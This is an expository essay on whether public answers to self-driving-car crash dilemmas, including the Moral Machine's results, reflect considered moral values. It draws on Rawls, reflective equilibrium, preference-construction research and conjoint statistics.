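# Do Survey Answers About Self-Driving Car Crashes Reflect Considered Moral Values?

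## Crash dilemmas, survey answers and ethics settings

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and accelerate for some or all of a journey. Such cars may crash less often than human drivers do, but they will still crash. Since the mid-2010s, psychologists, philosophers and engineers have therefore asked the public whom a car should spare when it cannot spare everyone. They usually ask about crash dilemmas, which are imagined accidents in which a vehicle must harm one party or another.

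In a simple crash dilemma, a self-driving car with one passenger is approaching three people on a pedestrian crossing when its brakes fail. If the car stays in its lane, it kills all three; if it swerves, it hits a concrete barrier and kills the passenger. Respondents read the scenario or see a drawing of it, then pick one of the two outcomes. All other details are fixed in advance, so the deaths are certain, nobody can jump clear, and the car cannot scrape along the barrier to lose speed. Other versions change the people involved. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) gives one in which the car either stays on track and kills a child or swerves and kills two women.

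### From the trolley to the car

This kind of dilemma goes back to 1967, when the British philosopher Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who could only steer from a track where five men were working to a track with one man on it. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson took up the case in 1976 and named it the trolley problem. In the version most people now know, a bystander pulls a lever.

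Philosophers valued the tram case for its contrast with others. Most people accept turning the tram towards the one man but reject killing a healthy patient so that his organs can save five others, although one person dies and five live either way. The difference between these responses needs explaining. Defenders of far-fetched cases, Paulo and colleagues report, argue that a stable contrast between responses to two similar scenes can be informative even if neither scene is realistic. Survey researchers instead count the answers and treat the majority as information about how the public wants cars to behave. This use depends much more on each answer being informative by itself.

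Few researchers who study crash dilemmas think they will occur often. Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, reject the idea that the dilemmas are blueprints for crash software. They consider them useful for showing which moral priorities conflict and add, following earlier work, that the conflict may appear only in the statistics. Suppose self-driving cars harmed fewer people overall, but a larger share of those harmed were pedestrians and a smaller share were car occupants. That would be a trade-off even if no single crash resembled a trolley case.

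Automation makes the old problem more practical because it changes when the decision is made. A driver whose brakes fail has a fraction of a second to react. Paulo and colleagues describe drivers' reactions in accidents as mostly fast and emotional rather than deliberate, and Kallioinen and colleagues note that we may excuse a driver who reacts wrongly. Engineers write driving software long before any particular crash, and the software can estimate the results of several manoeuvres within milliseconds. The outcome then depends on earlier decisions that people can be asked to justify, rather than on a driver's reflexes.

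The argument assumes that some crashes will remain unavoidable, which seems likely. *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*, an August 2026 article on the French motoring site Caradisiac, reports that David Twohig, who has worked for the robotaxi company Waymo, calls the self-driving trolley problem a myth because such a car should in theory never reach a point where it cannot prevent the accident. That seems too strong. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Stanford mechanical engineer Chris Gerdes lists exceptions: another driver runs a red light, a part fails, a tree falls, or a sinkhole opens. The safety record so far also points to fewer crashes rather than none. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) says industry reviews covering roughly 7 million miles of driving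 by highly automated vehicles found 85% fewer injury-causing crashes. Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) recounts that an interviewer at a conference that year asked Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, whether society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi.

### What researchers ask people

An answer to a crash dilemma is a stated preference, meaning what a person says should happen, or says they would choose, in a hypothetical case. Economists usually contrast stated preferences with those they infer from behavior, especially from what people buy. For crash dilemmas, there is little behavior to study. Experimenters cannot stage fatal accidents, and no dealer sells the same car with a choice of crash rules, so there are no purchases to examine. Real collisions don't help much either, because a swerve made in half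 a second may result from reflexes rather than the driver's priorities.

There is also a political reason: self-driving cars need public acceptance and could lose it by following a crash rule that most people find abhorrent. Paulo and colleagues report that the team behind the Moral Machine, an online survey that has collected about 40 million decisions, thought ethicists' recommendations would be useless if they strayed too far from what laypeople accept. Surveys can collect stated preferences cheaply, in large numbers and across many countries, but respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly.

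Researchers have in fact put several different questions to people, and discussions of the results often run four of them together.

One question is what the car should do in this crash. Kallioinen and colleagues put it to 184 people, who wore virtual-reality headsets and watched pairs of short animations. In each animation, a car veered towards one group or the other. Participants then picked the more acceptable action and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A person can make this judgement about a single case without having any view about other cases.

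Asking what rule all cars should follow is different, because a rule covers every crash of its kind, including those in which the respondent is the passenger or is on the crossing. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, put this question to 186 people in the United Kingdom and 346 in Japan, reminding them that they might be in either position. Someone could want the car in our example to swerve and still oppose a law requiring every car always to swerve, perhaps because they worry about how pedestrians would behave once they knew of it.

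The same respondents also told the researchers which car they would buy. They first imagined that in ten years a driverless car would cost the same as a regular car, have the same features and be safer, and then chose the program they wanted in their own car. Later they chose between pairs of cars that differed in both program and price, at £15,000, £19,000 or £23,000. Answers to such questions reflect money, family and fear as well as moral opinion.

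Finally, researchers can approximate what a person would do at the wheel by having participants steer in a driving simulator. Kallioinen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people programming a self-driving car were more willing to endanger its occupants to protect pedestrians than people driving in a simulator were.

Some published studies blur the four questions. Takaguchi and colleagues tabulate thirteen earlier studies and separate purchase choices from "Moral Algorithm Preference". They define the latter as covering both how respondents think driverless cars should respond and what respondents would choose themselves, so they group studies in which participants steered a virtual car with online polls about programming. Only two of the thirteen studies asked about buying. A person can answer two of the four questions differently without being confused or insincere, just as someone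 can think the speed limit should be lower and still drive at the current one. Because the four questions are not equivalent, different answers to them are not evidence of unstable values.

### Personal and mandatory ethics settings

Someone has to decide what rule a self-driving car follows in an unavoidable crash. A personal ethics setting is a rule that the vehicle's owner or user selects in advance, while a mandatory ethics setting is a single rule that an authority imposes on all vehicles. In the example of the failed brakes, a car whose owner had selected "protect the occupants" would drive on into the three pedestrians, and a car whose owner had selected "save the most lives" would hit the barrier. Under a mandatory setting, both cars would do the same thing, whatever their owners thought of it.

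Authors attach different assumptions to these terms. In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović assumes that personal settings would mostly be selfish and that a mandatory one would be impartial. He argues for a third option, in which cars have no rule for choosing one human life over another. His assumptions may turn out to be right, but they are about the content of the rule, while the definitions cover only who chooses it. An owner could choose to put pedestrians first, and a government could require cars to protect their occupants. Takaguchi and colleagues offered their respondents programs that save pedestrians, save occupants or save the greater number, as well as random choice.

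The timing of the choice also varies. In that survey the buyer chooses, possibly years before any crash. *Accidents Involving Autonomous Vehicles* instead proposes an "Ethical Knob", a device that lets the passenger select among settings that correspond to different moral approaches. It argues that cars should not come with an answer to such dilemmas already programmed, and that the task and burden of deciding belong to the passenger. Lin (2014) was an early opponent of the idea, in *Here's a Terrible Idea*, and *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* offers a compromise with mandated defaults. Even the knob has to be set before the emergency, because the passenger would have no time to adjust it after the brakes fail.

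### What vehicles do at present

No vehicle on sale or in service appears to offer its owner or passengers an ethics setting of either sort, and the current market offers little opportunity for one. According to a July 2026 review by the Congressional Research Service, privately owned American cars have either Level 2 systems, which the driver must supervise at all times, or the less common Level 3 systems, which require the driver to take over when the car leaves its permitted conditions. Level 4 vehicles, which need no human driver within a limited area, run mainly as taxi and ride-hailing services in cities such as Phoenix, Los Angeles and Atlanta. Level 5 cars, which could drive themselves anywhere, are not available. So the cars that most resemble those in the surveys belong to fleets, and their riders do not configure them. Smith goes further in *Professor Bryant Walker Smith's Answers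 to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, written for a US Senate committee in 2026. He considers the companies that develop and deploy automated vehicles to be the ones operating them.

A passengers-first setting would also face a legal obstacle in Europe. Under the European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, a driving system that faces an unavoidable risk to human life may not weigh people by personal characteristics, a ban that a German government ethics commission had already recommended. The rules add that protection of people outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated" to protection of those inside, and that the system should take account of how vulnerable the road users are. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amended the rules in March 2026, did not change these clauses. The clauses provide only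 part of a mandatory setting. They rule out weighing people by age, for instance, but do not specify whether three lives outweigh one, so they do not settle the example. Regulation is also becoming more uniform. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations vehicle forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June, with common safety requirements and a shared method of validation.

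Software without an ethics setting is not necessarily neutral between road users. Gerdes accepts as fair the manufacturers' statement that they program cars to be safe and do not program trolley problems. But he points out that a car in an unavoidable collision will do something, whether its designers planned that behaviour or it emerged from their other rules. Under the proposal he developed with Ford, the car owes every road user a duty of care and must never bring an uninvolved person into a conflict that somebody else created.

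Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, show how such priorities enter ordinary motion planning, the part of the software that picks the car's path over the next few seconds. Many planners minimise risk, which the paper defines as the expected severity of a collision, given uncertainty about where everyone will be. But published planners have mostly computed that risk from the car's own side or assumed that it is the same for both parties. The risk often differs between them. A cyclist fares far worse in a collision than the car's occupants, and another driver who has the car in a blind spot cannot predict its next move.

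Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore compute two costs, one for the risk that other road users pose to the car (J_e, "egoistic") and one for the risk that the car poses to them (J_a, "altruistic"). Each adds up the risk over the planning period and averages it over the other road users. A third, "collective" cost is the mean of the two:

J_c = (J_e + J_a) / 2

They ran 683 simulated traffic scenarios under each approach. At one T-junction, the car that minimised J_e turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the car that minimised J_c stopped and let the vehicle pass. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner raised the risk to the car itself by 7.5 to 8.7% and cut the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3%. These percentages may not hold on real streets, because the other vehicles in the T-junction example did not react to the car and the researchers assigned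 by hand how well others could predict it. The choice of weights would remain on real streets, however, and equal weights are only one option. If the cost were written as w·J_e + (1 − w)·J_a, with w between 0 and 1, whoever fixed w would in effect be choosing an ethics setting that affects every left turn as well as the rare crash.

Tolksdorf and colleagues observe that balancing these interests is currently left mainly to the designer. Sometimes no one writes down how much each interest should count. Tesla trains a single neural network on recordings of human driving. Its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, says in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* that cars constantly meet "mini-trolley problems" and that training on human data gives them values in line with ours. His examples are mild, such as whether to drive around a puddle or briefly enter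 an empty oncoming lane. How people drive in these situations may be a poor guide to what they would want a car to do in the dilemma with the three pedestrians and the passenger.

Designers and regulators who want the public's view on that harder matter have mostly stated preferences to go on, and those who favour a personal ethics setting would let one such preference govern a real car. How much weight these answers deserve depends on whether they express considered values or result from the wording of the question, the mood of the moment and the respondent's own stake in the outcome. Considered values are priorities that people would still endorse after reflecting with adequate information, time and calm.

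## What makes a moral judgement a considered one

The idea of a considered judgement comes mainly from the American philosopher John Rawls, who wanted to know which moral opinions an ethical theory has to fit. A theory need not fit opinions that people hold because they are frightened or stand to gain. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) set seven conditions for a considered judgement. The person judging must be safe from the foreseeable consequences of the verdict and must not stand to gain from it. The case must involve a real conflict of interests, preferably an easy and familiar one. The person must have looked carefully into the facts, after everyone concerned has had a fair chance to put their side, and must feel certain of the answer. The verdict must be stable, meaning that competent judges reach the same one on similar cases at other times and places. It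 must also be intuitive, by which Rawls meant that the person did not consciously derive it from an ethical principle, since a verdict derived from a principle could hardly support that principle.

An answer to a crash dilemma fails the demand for a real conflict, because the case is hypothetical. Rawls excluded hypothetical cases because people have had a chance to reflect on the problems they meet in ordinary life, but someone could, with effort, give a crash dilemma as much thought. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999; first published in 1971) gives a shorter account that drops the exclusion. Rawls there defines considered judgements as those that people make in conditions favourable to their sense of justice, where the common excuses for a mistake do not apply. He sets aside judgements that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain one way or the other.

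The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* summarises the conditions for a considered judgement as the ability, the opportunity and the desire to make the right decision. Someone answering a crash survey on a phone at a bus stop may have the ability, but has only twenty seconds to decide and, because nothing depends on the answer, little desire to get it right.

Philosophers disagree about whether to exclude hesitant judgements. Excluding them may distort a description of someone's moral outlook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone on the far right who feels some pull towards equality but isn't confident in it. Discarding that judgement would leave only the extreme ones. Crash dilemmas raise the same problem, because a respondent who hesitates may have noticed more than one who doesn't.

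### Reflective equilibrium

Judgements that people make in good conditions can still be distorted, so Rawls added a method for correcting them. A person compares her judgements about cases with general principles and revises either until they fit together, a state called reflective equilibrium. Suppose a woman thinks that a car should hit an old man rather than a child, and also believes that age is as irrelevant as race to how much a life counts. She cannot keep both views. She may drop her judgement about the crash or reconsider the principle.

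An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Reflective Equilibrium* (2003) by the philosopher Norman Daniels, describes a similar revision about medical care. Many people at first think that rationing treatment by age is as bad as rationing it by race. Then they notice that everyone ages but nobody changes race, so a policy that treats people differently at different ages need not create inequalities between them if it applies over their whole lives. Some of them come to accept age rationing under certain conditions. The woman could extend the argument to cars, since a rule that favours the young favours everyone for part of their lives. She would also have to consider people who were already old when the rule came in and never benefited from it.

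A person who only makes her existing opinions consistent reaches a narrow reflective equilibrium. To reach a wide one, she must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about matters such as responsibility and the nature of persons. Rawls thought moral philosophy should aim at the wide kind but doubted that anyone could fully reach it.

In *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics* (1979), Daniels objected to the common picture of a moral theory as a set of judgements plus the principles that account for them. He argued that there is no good way to justify a theory with only those two parts unless one gives the judgements a privileged status. Background theories can provide a further check, but only if they have some support of their own. Suppose the woman wants cars to put pedestrians first, and defends this with the theory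 that passengers accept the risk when they get in. If she believes the theory only because it supports her view about pedestrians, it adds nothing to her case.

Different people may reach different reflective equilibria, and Rawls left open whether even one person has only one to reach. Since nobody finishes the process, whether a value counts as considered depends partly on how much scrutiny it has withstood.

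### Preferences that people construct while answering

Rawls assumed that people already have a sense of justice and that good conditions bring it out. Psychologists who study decisions have found reasons to doubt that people have ready-made preferences. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) uses a baseball umpire's remark about pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them," to illustrate the view that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it.

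Much of the evidence concerns procedure invariance, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking should yield the same ranking of options. Slovic and the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein tested it on the floor of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. A typical pair of bets looked like this:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12 to win 12 chips | 1/12 to lose 24 chips |
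| Riskier bet | 2/12 to win 79 chips | 10/12 to lose 5 chips |

Each bet is worth nine chips on average, and gamblers chose the two about equally often. But when they named the lowest price they would sell each bet for, about 88% put a higher price on the riskier one. So did 87% of those who had just chosen the safer one. Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little, while people choosing between bets give more weight to the odds.

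Economists tried hard to get rid of the effect, including by raising the stakes, and mostly failed. It did disappear in market experiments that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but nobody gets that sort of training in crash dilemmas.

The pattern also appears when the options involve deaths on the road. In a study that Slovic describes, 67% of respondents chose a highway safety programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life over a cheaper one that saved fewer. Other respondents saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in a number that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Constructed preferences may also be short-lived. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that shifts in people's preferences during a decision had disappeared a week later in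 one experiment and within 15 minutes in another.

A value can be both constructed and considered, provided that the person built it with care and still holds it after the survey. Slovic reports a proposal that researchers who survey people about the environment should work like architects, helping respondents to build an answer they can defend. Rawls's reflective person also builds her moral view, since she may finish with principles that had never occurred to her.

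### Five tests

Rawls's conditions and the psychologists' work on invariance suggest five things to check before treating an answer to a crash dilemma as expressing a considered value.

1. The person gives the same answer when the wording or the method of asking changes but the morally relevant facts do not.
2. The person gives the same answer on another day, unless a reason to change has appeared.
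3. The answer survives further information and reflection.
4. The answer fits general principles that the person accepts.
5. The answer survives a change in the person's own stake, for example from passenger to pedestrian.

Applying these takes care, because whether a redescription is irrelevant can itself be a moral question. A researcher might rewrite a dilemma so that the car kills a pedestrian by staying in its lane instead of by swerving. The number of deaths is the same, but someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die will see a different case and may reasonably answer differently. A change in what respondents have at stake can also give them a real reason to change their answer. A mother whose child is in the car may believe that parents owe their own children special protection. She should then allow every other parent the same priority, since an answer that claims it only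 for herself reflects her stake.

Passing any one test is weak evidence that a judgement is considered. A man might say that the car should hit a homeless person rather than an executive however the researcher words the case, say so again a month later, and hold to it even if he were homeless himself. His answer could still come from a prejudice he has never examined. If he withdrew it after learning that his beliefs about homeless people were false, the new information would have revealed the prejudice when rewording, repetition and a change of stake had not. Fitting a principle is not enough either. Rawls points out that officials could run even a caste society consistently, treating like cases alike.

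A person can also have a steady bias but reject it in principle. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, imagine a survey that forces people to choose between black and white victims. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but that would not mean the respondents want to share the road with racist cars.

The man in the example could conceivably pass all five tests. He could correct his factual mistakes, hear every argument, and settle on the principle that society should protect its highest earners first. That principle would then be one of his considered values, and other people could still think it wrong. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly argues that we can accept that someone has searched conscientiously for reflective equilibrium without accepting that the resulting principles are justified.

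Changing an answer does not make a judgement less considered if the person has a reason for the change. In the case of the car with failed brakes, one passenger and three people on the crossing, a woman might say that the car should swerve into the barrier. If she then reads that a car hitting the barrier at that speed would probably spin back onto the crossing, she might change her answer while still giving priority to saving the most lives. She might also change that priority after hearing a good argument against it, which reflective equilibrium allows and sometimes requires. Unless a repetition test makes an exception for changes made for a reason, it will favour people who stick to their answers despite good reasons to change them.

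Researchers cannot observe reasons directly, but Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, propose some signs that a person changed a moral judgement for a reason. The change should usually last, and the person should often be able to report having thought about the case or discussed it. If the person returns to their original answer a week later, it is less likely that they changed it for a reason.

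### The central argument

The main doubt about crash surveys can now take the form of a short argument:

- Premise 1: A considered value gives the same verdict on the same case unless the person gains a reason to change.
- Premise 2: People's answers to crash dilemmas change without such a reason.
- Conclusion: The answers do not reliably express considered values.

The conclusion needs the word "reliably" because not everyone's answers change. Some respondents may have thought hard about the matter and would answer the same way for years. Researchers who survey each person only once cannot identify these respondents.

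Premise 2 can be tested by experiment, and some evidence supports it. Bigman and Gray found that many people choose equal treatment once a survey offers it. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports that people often judge morally equivalent cases differently at first. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, an average of 14% of participants reversed their judgement of a trolley-type dilemma within about a week, mostly without any sign of a reason.

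Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong support Premise 1, a claim about what values are, by noting that psychologists and philosophers commonly expect values to keep a person's judgements consistent across many situations. Someone who values honesty should object to lies whether the liar is talking to a friend or to a stranger. If values keep judgements consistent across different cases, they should at least do so when the case is the same. Nobody minds if a diner's tastes change from pasta one day to pizza the next, but a person who condemns capital punishment on Monday and approves of it on Tuesday should explain the change. At most one of those verdicts can be correct, and without an independent way to tell which, we have little reason to trust either.

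### Close calls

Even so, someone with settled values may waver because a case is close. Consider the dilemma in which a car kills either one child or two women. A man who cares about both the number of deaths and the years of life lost might find the two outcomes almost equally bad. Let d be the difference in how bad he thinks they are. Suppose that mood, tiredness and other passing influences add a random amount to this difference each time he answers, with a normal distribution, a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. He then favours the child with probability

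p = Φ(d/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance that his answers on two separate days will differ is 2p(1 − p). If d is zero, he contradicts himself half the time. If d equals σ, he does so 27% of the time, and if d is twice σ, about 4%. His values, which d represents, are the same throughout.

This is a good objection to premise 1 as stated, but it does little to defend the surveys. When d is close to zero, the man's considered verdict is that the outcomes are about equally bad. That verdict may be stable, but a forced choice gives him no way to express it. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls proposed that when claims are equally strong and cannot all be satisfied, people should choose by an impartially arbitrary method, such as seeing who draws the highest card. If the man would gladly let a card decide, his choice of the child in a survey doesn't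 show that he thinks cars should spare children.

A large majority could choose the same option even when each person finds the two nearly equal. In a 1975 experiment, Slovic had participants adjust pairs of options, such as baseball players with different batting averages and home-run totals, until the two seemed equally good. When the participants chose between them in a later session, they tended to pick the option that was better on the more important attribute. Similarly, most people might choose to spare the child even if they think the outcomes are equal, simply because youth is the easiest reason to give.

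### Outcomes that a person cannot rank

Other respondents may be unable to rank the outcomes, which is different from finding them tied. If two outcomes are tied, making one slightly worse should settle the matter. But a woman might be torn between what a carmaker owes the passenger who trusted its product and what it owes a pedestrian who never agreed to any risk. Adding a broken wrist to either person's injuries would not settle the question for her. Krantz, whom Slovic quotes, suggests that people may have only a partial ordering of their options because they pursue goals with no common measure. Rawls also allows that one person may be torn between opposing conceptions of justice.

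The woman might save the passenger on Monday and the pedestrian on Thursday while standing by both commitments on both days. Her answers don't show that she has no serious moral views. She lacks a considered priority between these two parties, which is what a designer would want to learn from her. Premise 1 should therefore be restricted to cases that a person's considered values settle. In those cases, the values lead to the same verdict each time unless the person gains a reason to change. The narrower conclusion is that an unstable answer is poor evidence of a priority that settles the case, though the person may still have considered values that bear on it.

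Research on preference reversals suggests another way that answers could change while values stay constant. *Utility Invariance Despite Labile Preferences* examines how people's preferences among apartments differ between choosing and rating. It proposes that the more important attribute affects choices more than ratings, while the underlying value people place on things can stay the same. If crash dilemmas work this way, a researcher with several methods and the right model might recover stable values from unstable answers, but a single forced choice would not be enough. The theory concerns differences between methods, so it does not explain why someone would answer the same question differently a week later.

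### Measurement error

Some changes in answers may involve neither values nor judgements, because people misread drawings, press the wrong key and get bored. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong raise this possibility about their own results, suggesting that moral judgements in real life might be quite stable even if answers in an online study are not. Strictly speaking, this does not affect premise 1, which is about verdicts. It casts doubt on premise 2, because an answer can change when the person's verdict has not.

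Random error has a limited effect on the overall result of a survey. Suppose that a share q of people favour sparing the pedestrians and that each respondent records the opposite of their view with probability e. The share who appear to favour the pedestrians is then

q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e.

If 80% of people favour one of two options, and each person has a 10% chance of carelessly choosing the other, the survey will show 74% in favour. The majority shrinks but stays on the same side as long as the chance of a careless answer is below 50%. Careless answers of this kind therefore cannot explain a majority that changes sides when researchers reword the question.

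They also matter much less for a mandatory ethics setting, which would draw on thousands of people's answers, than for a personal one. An owner who picks a rule on the day of purchase gives only one answer, so other people's answers can't offset a mistake in it.

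## What the Moral Machine asked and what it found

The largest collection of answers to crash dilemmas comes from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed the 39.61 million decisions that people in 233 countries and territories had made there by 20 December 2017. About 2.3 million people took part.

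### A session on the site

A visitor sees two drawings of a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car stays on course in one and swerves in the other, and skulls mark the characters who die. The visitor answers the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by choosing one of the drawings. A "see description" button reveals text, hidden by default, that lists the characters and their fates.

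Each session presented 13 dilemmas. The site then showed visitors which characters they had spared and sacrificed most, and compared their priorities with those of other users. Visitors could leave midway or go on to further sessions. Awad and colleagues discarded the 33,838 answers that took more than 30 minutes but reported no minimum time, so an answer given after one second apparently counted as much as one given after five minutes' thought.

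The question asks for a verdict on a single crash, although the authors hoped that the verdicts would inform rules.

One click reveals little about the visitor's reasons. In one dilemma from the paper, a car that stays on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. A visitor who spares the passengers may want to protect the boy, to hold jaywalkers responsible, to put passengers first or to keep the car in its lane.

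To separate such reasons, the site varies the features over many dilemmas. Of the thirteen, two focus on each of six attributes: the characters' sex, age, fitness, social status, species and number. These twelve dilemmas also vary in which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The site draws these twelve from about 26 million possible dilemmas, and the thirteenth is random.

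Some of the labels are broader than they sound. "Young" means the younger of two groups, so a dilemma about age may involve a choice between a boy and a man, or between a man and an old man. In a dilemma about number, one side has the same characters as the other plus one to four more, which can include cats.

### The average marginal component effect

Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, in which researchers show people options that differ in several ways at once and work out how much each difference matters. A phone maker might use it to learn whether customers care more about battery life or screen size. For each attribute the analysis yields an average marginal component effect (AMCE). According to *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), this is the average change in the probability that people choose an option when one attribute changes and the others stay fixed,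 averaged over all the combinations of those other attributes. In symbols,

AMCE = E[Y(a, Z) − Y(b, Z)].

For crash dilemmas, Y is the probability that respondents spare a group, and a and b are two levels of an attribute, such as young and old. Z stands for all the other attributes, and E denotes the average over them.

The AMCE for age was 0.49. People could easily misread this as 49% of respondents wanting to spare the young. In these dilemmas a younger group always faces an older one, and respondents must spare one of them. If they spare the younger group in a share p of the dilemmas, they spare the older group in the remaining 1 − p. The AMCE is the difference:

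p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

Setting 2p − 1 equal to 0.49 gives p = 0.745. Respondents therefore spared the younger group in about 74.5% of such choices. The same conversion works for the other attributes, because the main analysis always compares opposites. Paulo and colleagues list all nine AMCEs, and the last column here converts them:

| Respondents tended to spare | Over | AMCE | Share of choices |
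|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More characters | Fewer characters | 0.51 | 75.5% |
| The young | The old | 0.49 | 74.5% |
| Pedestrians crossing legally | Pedestrians crossing illegally | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| People of higher status (executives) | People of lower status (homeless people) | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| The fit | The less fit | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women | Men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians | Passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
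| Whoever survives if the car stays on course | Whoever survives if it swerves | 0.06 | 53% |

For the preferences at the bottom of the table, respondents split almost evenly between the two options. The differences are still reliably distinct from zero because the analysis covers 35.2 million decisions, which makes the standard errors tiny. But a precise estimate of a slight average tendency doesn't show that anyone holds the preference firmly.

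"The Moral Machine Experiment" also compared single characters with an ordinary adult. The probability of sparing a girl was 15 percentage points higher, and that of sparing a cat 16 points lower. Respondents were most protective of a baby in a stroller, followed by a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. Criminals ranked below dogs and above cats. Few people would defend a law that ranked a burglar's life below a dog's, so it is hard to see this last result as a considered value.

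Majorities on the Moral Machine are smaller than those researchers find when they ask people directly. Bigman and Gray asked about one feature at a time, whereas the Moral Machine varied several together. Paulo and colleagues report that when Bigman and Gray's respondents had to favour one group, 96.1% wanted cars programmed to save children rather than elderly people, and 99.6% wanted them to save more lives rather than fewer. The majorities on the Moral Machine preferred the same groups, which counts in favour of both studies. But Moral Machine users spared the smaller group in almost a quarter of the dilemmas about number, and hardly anyone endorses that as a policy.

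Several things could explain the gap. The studies had different samples, and Bigman and Gray asked about programming rather than about a particular crash. Someone who wants cars to save the greater number may make an exception when the larger group is jaywalking. Other people probably misread the drawings or clicked too fast. Awad and colleagues found larger effects among visitors who had opened the text description, so they suggest that their main results may be underestimates. That is plausible, although people who open the description may be more careful to begin with.

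### What an AMCE cannot show

An AMCE combines how many people hold a preference with how much it influences their choices. Take the 0.10 for pedestrians over passengers, which means that respondents spared the pedestrians 55% of the time. Three quite different populations would produce it:

- 55% of people always spare the pedestrians and 45% always spare the passengers.
- 10% always spare the pedestrians, while the rest ignore the distinction and split evenly.
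- Everyone leans very slightly towards pedestrians and usually decides on other grounds.

A regulator would want to know which of these is true. People in the first population have firm and opposed convictions, so any mandatory ethics setting would offend nearly half of them. In the second and third populations, most people would hardly care which group the rule favoured.

An AMCE isn't a majority vote either. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, prove that it can point in the opposite direction from what most people prefer, even if every respondent is rational. Suppose that six people in ten would spare pedestrians if all else were equal. They care more about who the characters are, however, and let this decide the matter in four dilemmas out of five. In those dilemmas the pedestrians win half the time. The six therefore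 spare pedestrians in

1/5 + (4/5 × 1/2) = 60%

of their choices. The other four people always spare the passengers. Over all ten people, pedestrians survive in 0.6 × 60% = 36% of choices, and the AMCE is −0.28. The result appears to favour passengers, although most of the group would put pedestrians first.

This property can be an advantage in research on elections, because candidates differ in many ways at once and a preference that never changes anyone's vote should count for little in a forecast. But a legislature writing rules for cars may have to settle one issue by itself, such as whether software may take age into account at all. It would then help to know how many people accept the principle, which the AMCE does not measure. Individual records would not help much, since a complete session includes only two dilemmas designed to test age.

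Some researchers prefer marginal means, the average rates at which people choose options with a given feature. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in which 14,239 people chose between proposals for regulating AI, uses them because earlier work found them better for measuring overall support and comparing subgroups. In the Moral Machine data, the marginal mean for the young is the 74.5% in the table. This is easier to understand than an AMCE of 0.49, but it also combines how many people hold a preference with how strongly they hold it.

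AMCEs also depend on which dilemmas the researchers include. Late in the study, the team added a few that set similar groups against each other, such as men against men, but left them out of the main results because including them would have made the comparison between attributes unfair. Awad and colleagues estimate that including them with equal weight would have halved the effects of sex, age, fitness, status and species. For example, if half of the young groups had faced other young groups, respondents would have spared a young group about 62% of the time and an old group about 38%, so the AMCE for age would have dropped from 0.49 to about 0.25. The effect of number would have stayed the same and the effect of crossing legally would have grown. Crossing legally would then have outranked youth, even though respondents' preferences were the same. The numbers in the table therefore apply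 to one set of dilemmas, and their order is only a rough guide to what the public cares about most.

### Differences between respondents

In October 2016 the site added an optional survey after each session about age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. Awad and colleagues analysed the decisions of 492,921 people who completed it. They entered all six traits into their regressions together, since young respondents, for example, were more likely to be women. None of the traits changed the probability of the more popular choice by as much as 0.1.

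The most notable differences concerned respondents' sex and religiosity. Men were less inclined than women to spare female characters, by 0.06. The published article gives this figure as "0.06%", but the regressions apparently use a scale from 0 to 1, so it probably means six percentage points. That is small compared with the preference for humans over pets, but large compared with the preference for women over men, where the overall split is only 56 to 44. An increase of one standard deviation in religiosity was associated with a 0.09 greater inclination to spare humans over pets and, according to the accepted manuscript, a 0.08 smaller inclination to spare pedestrians who were crossing legally.

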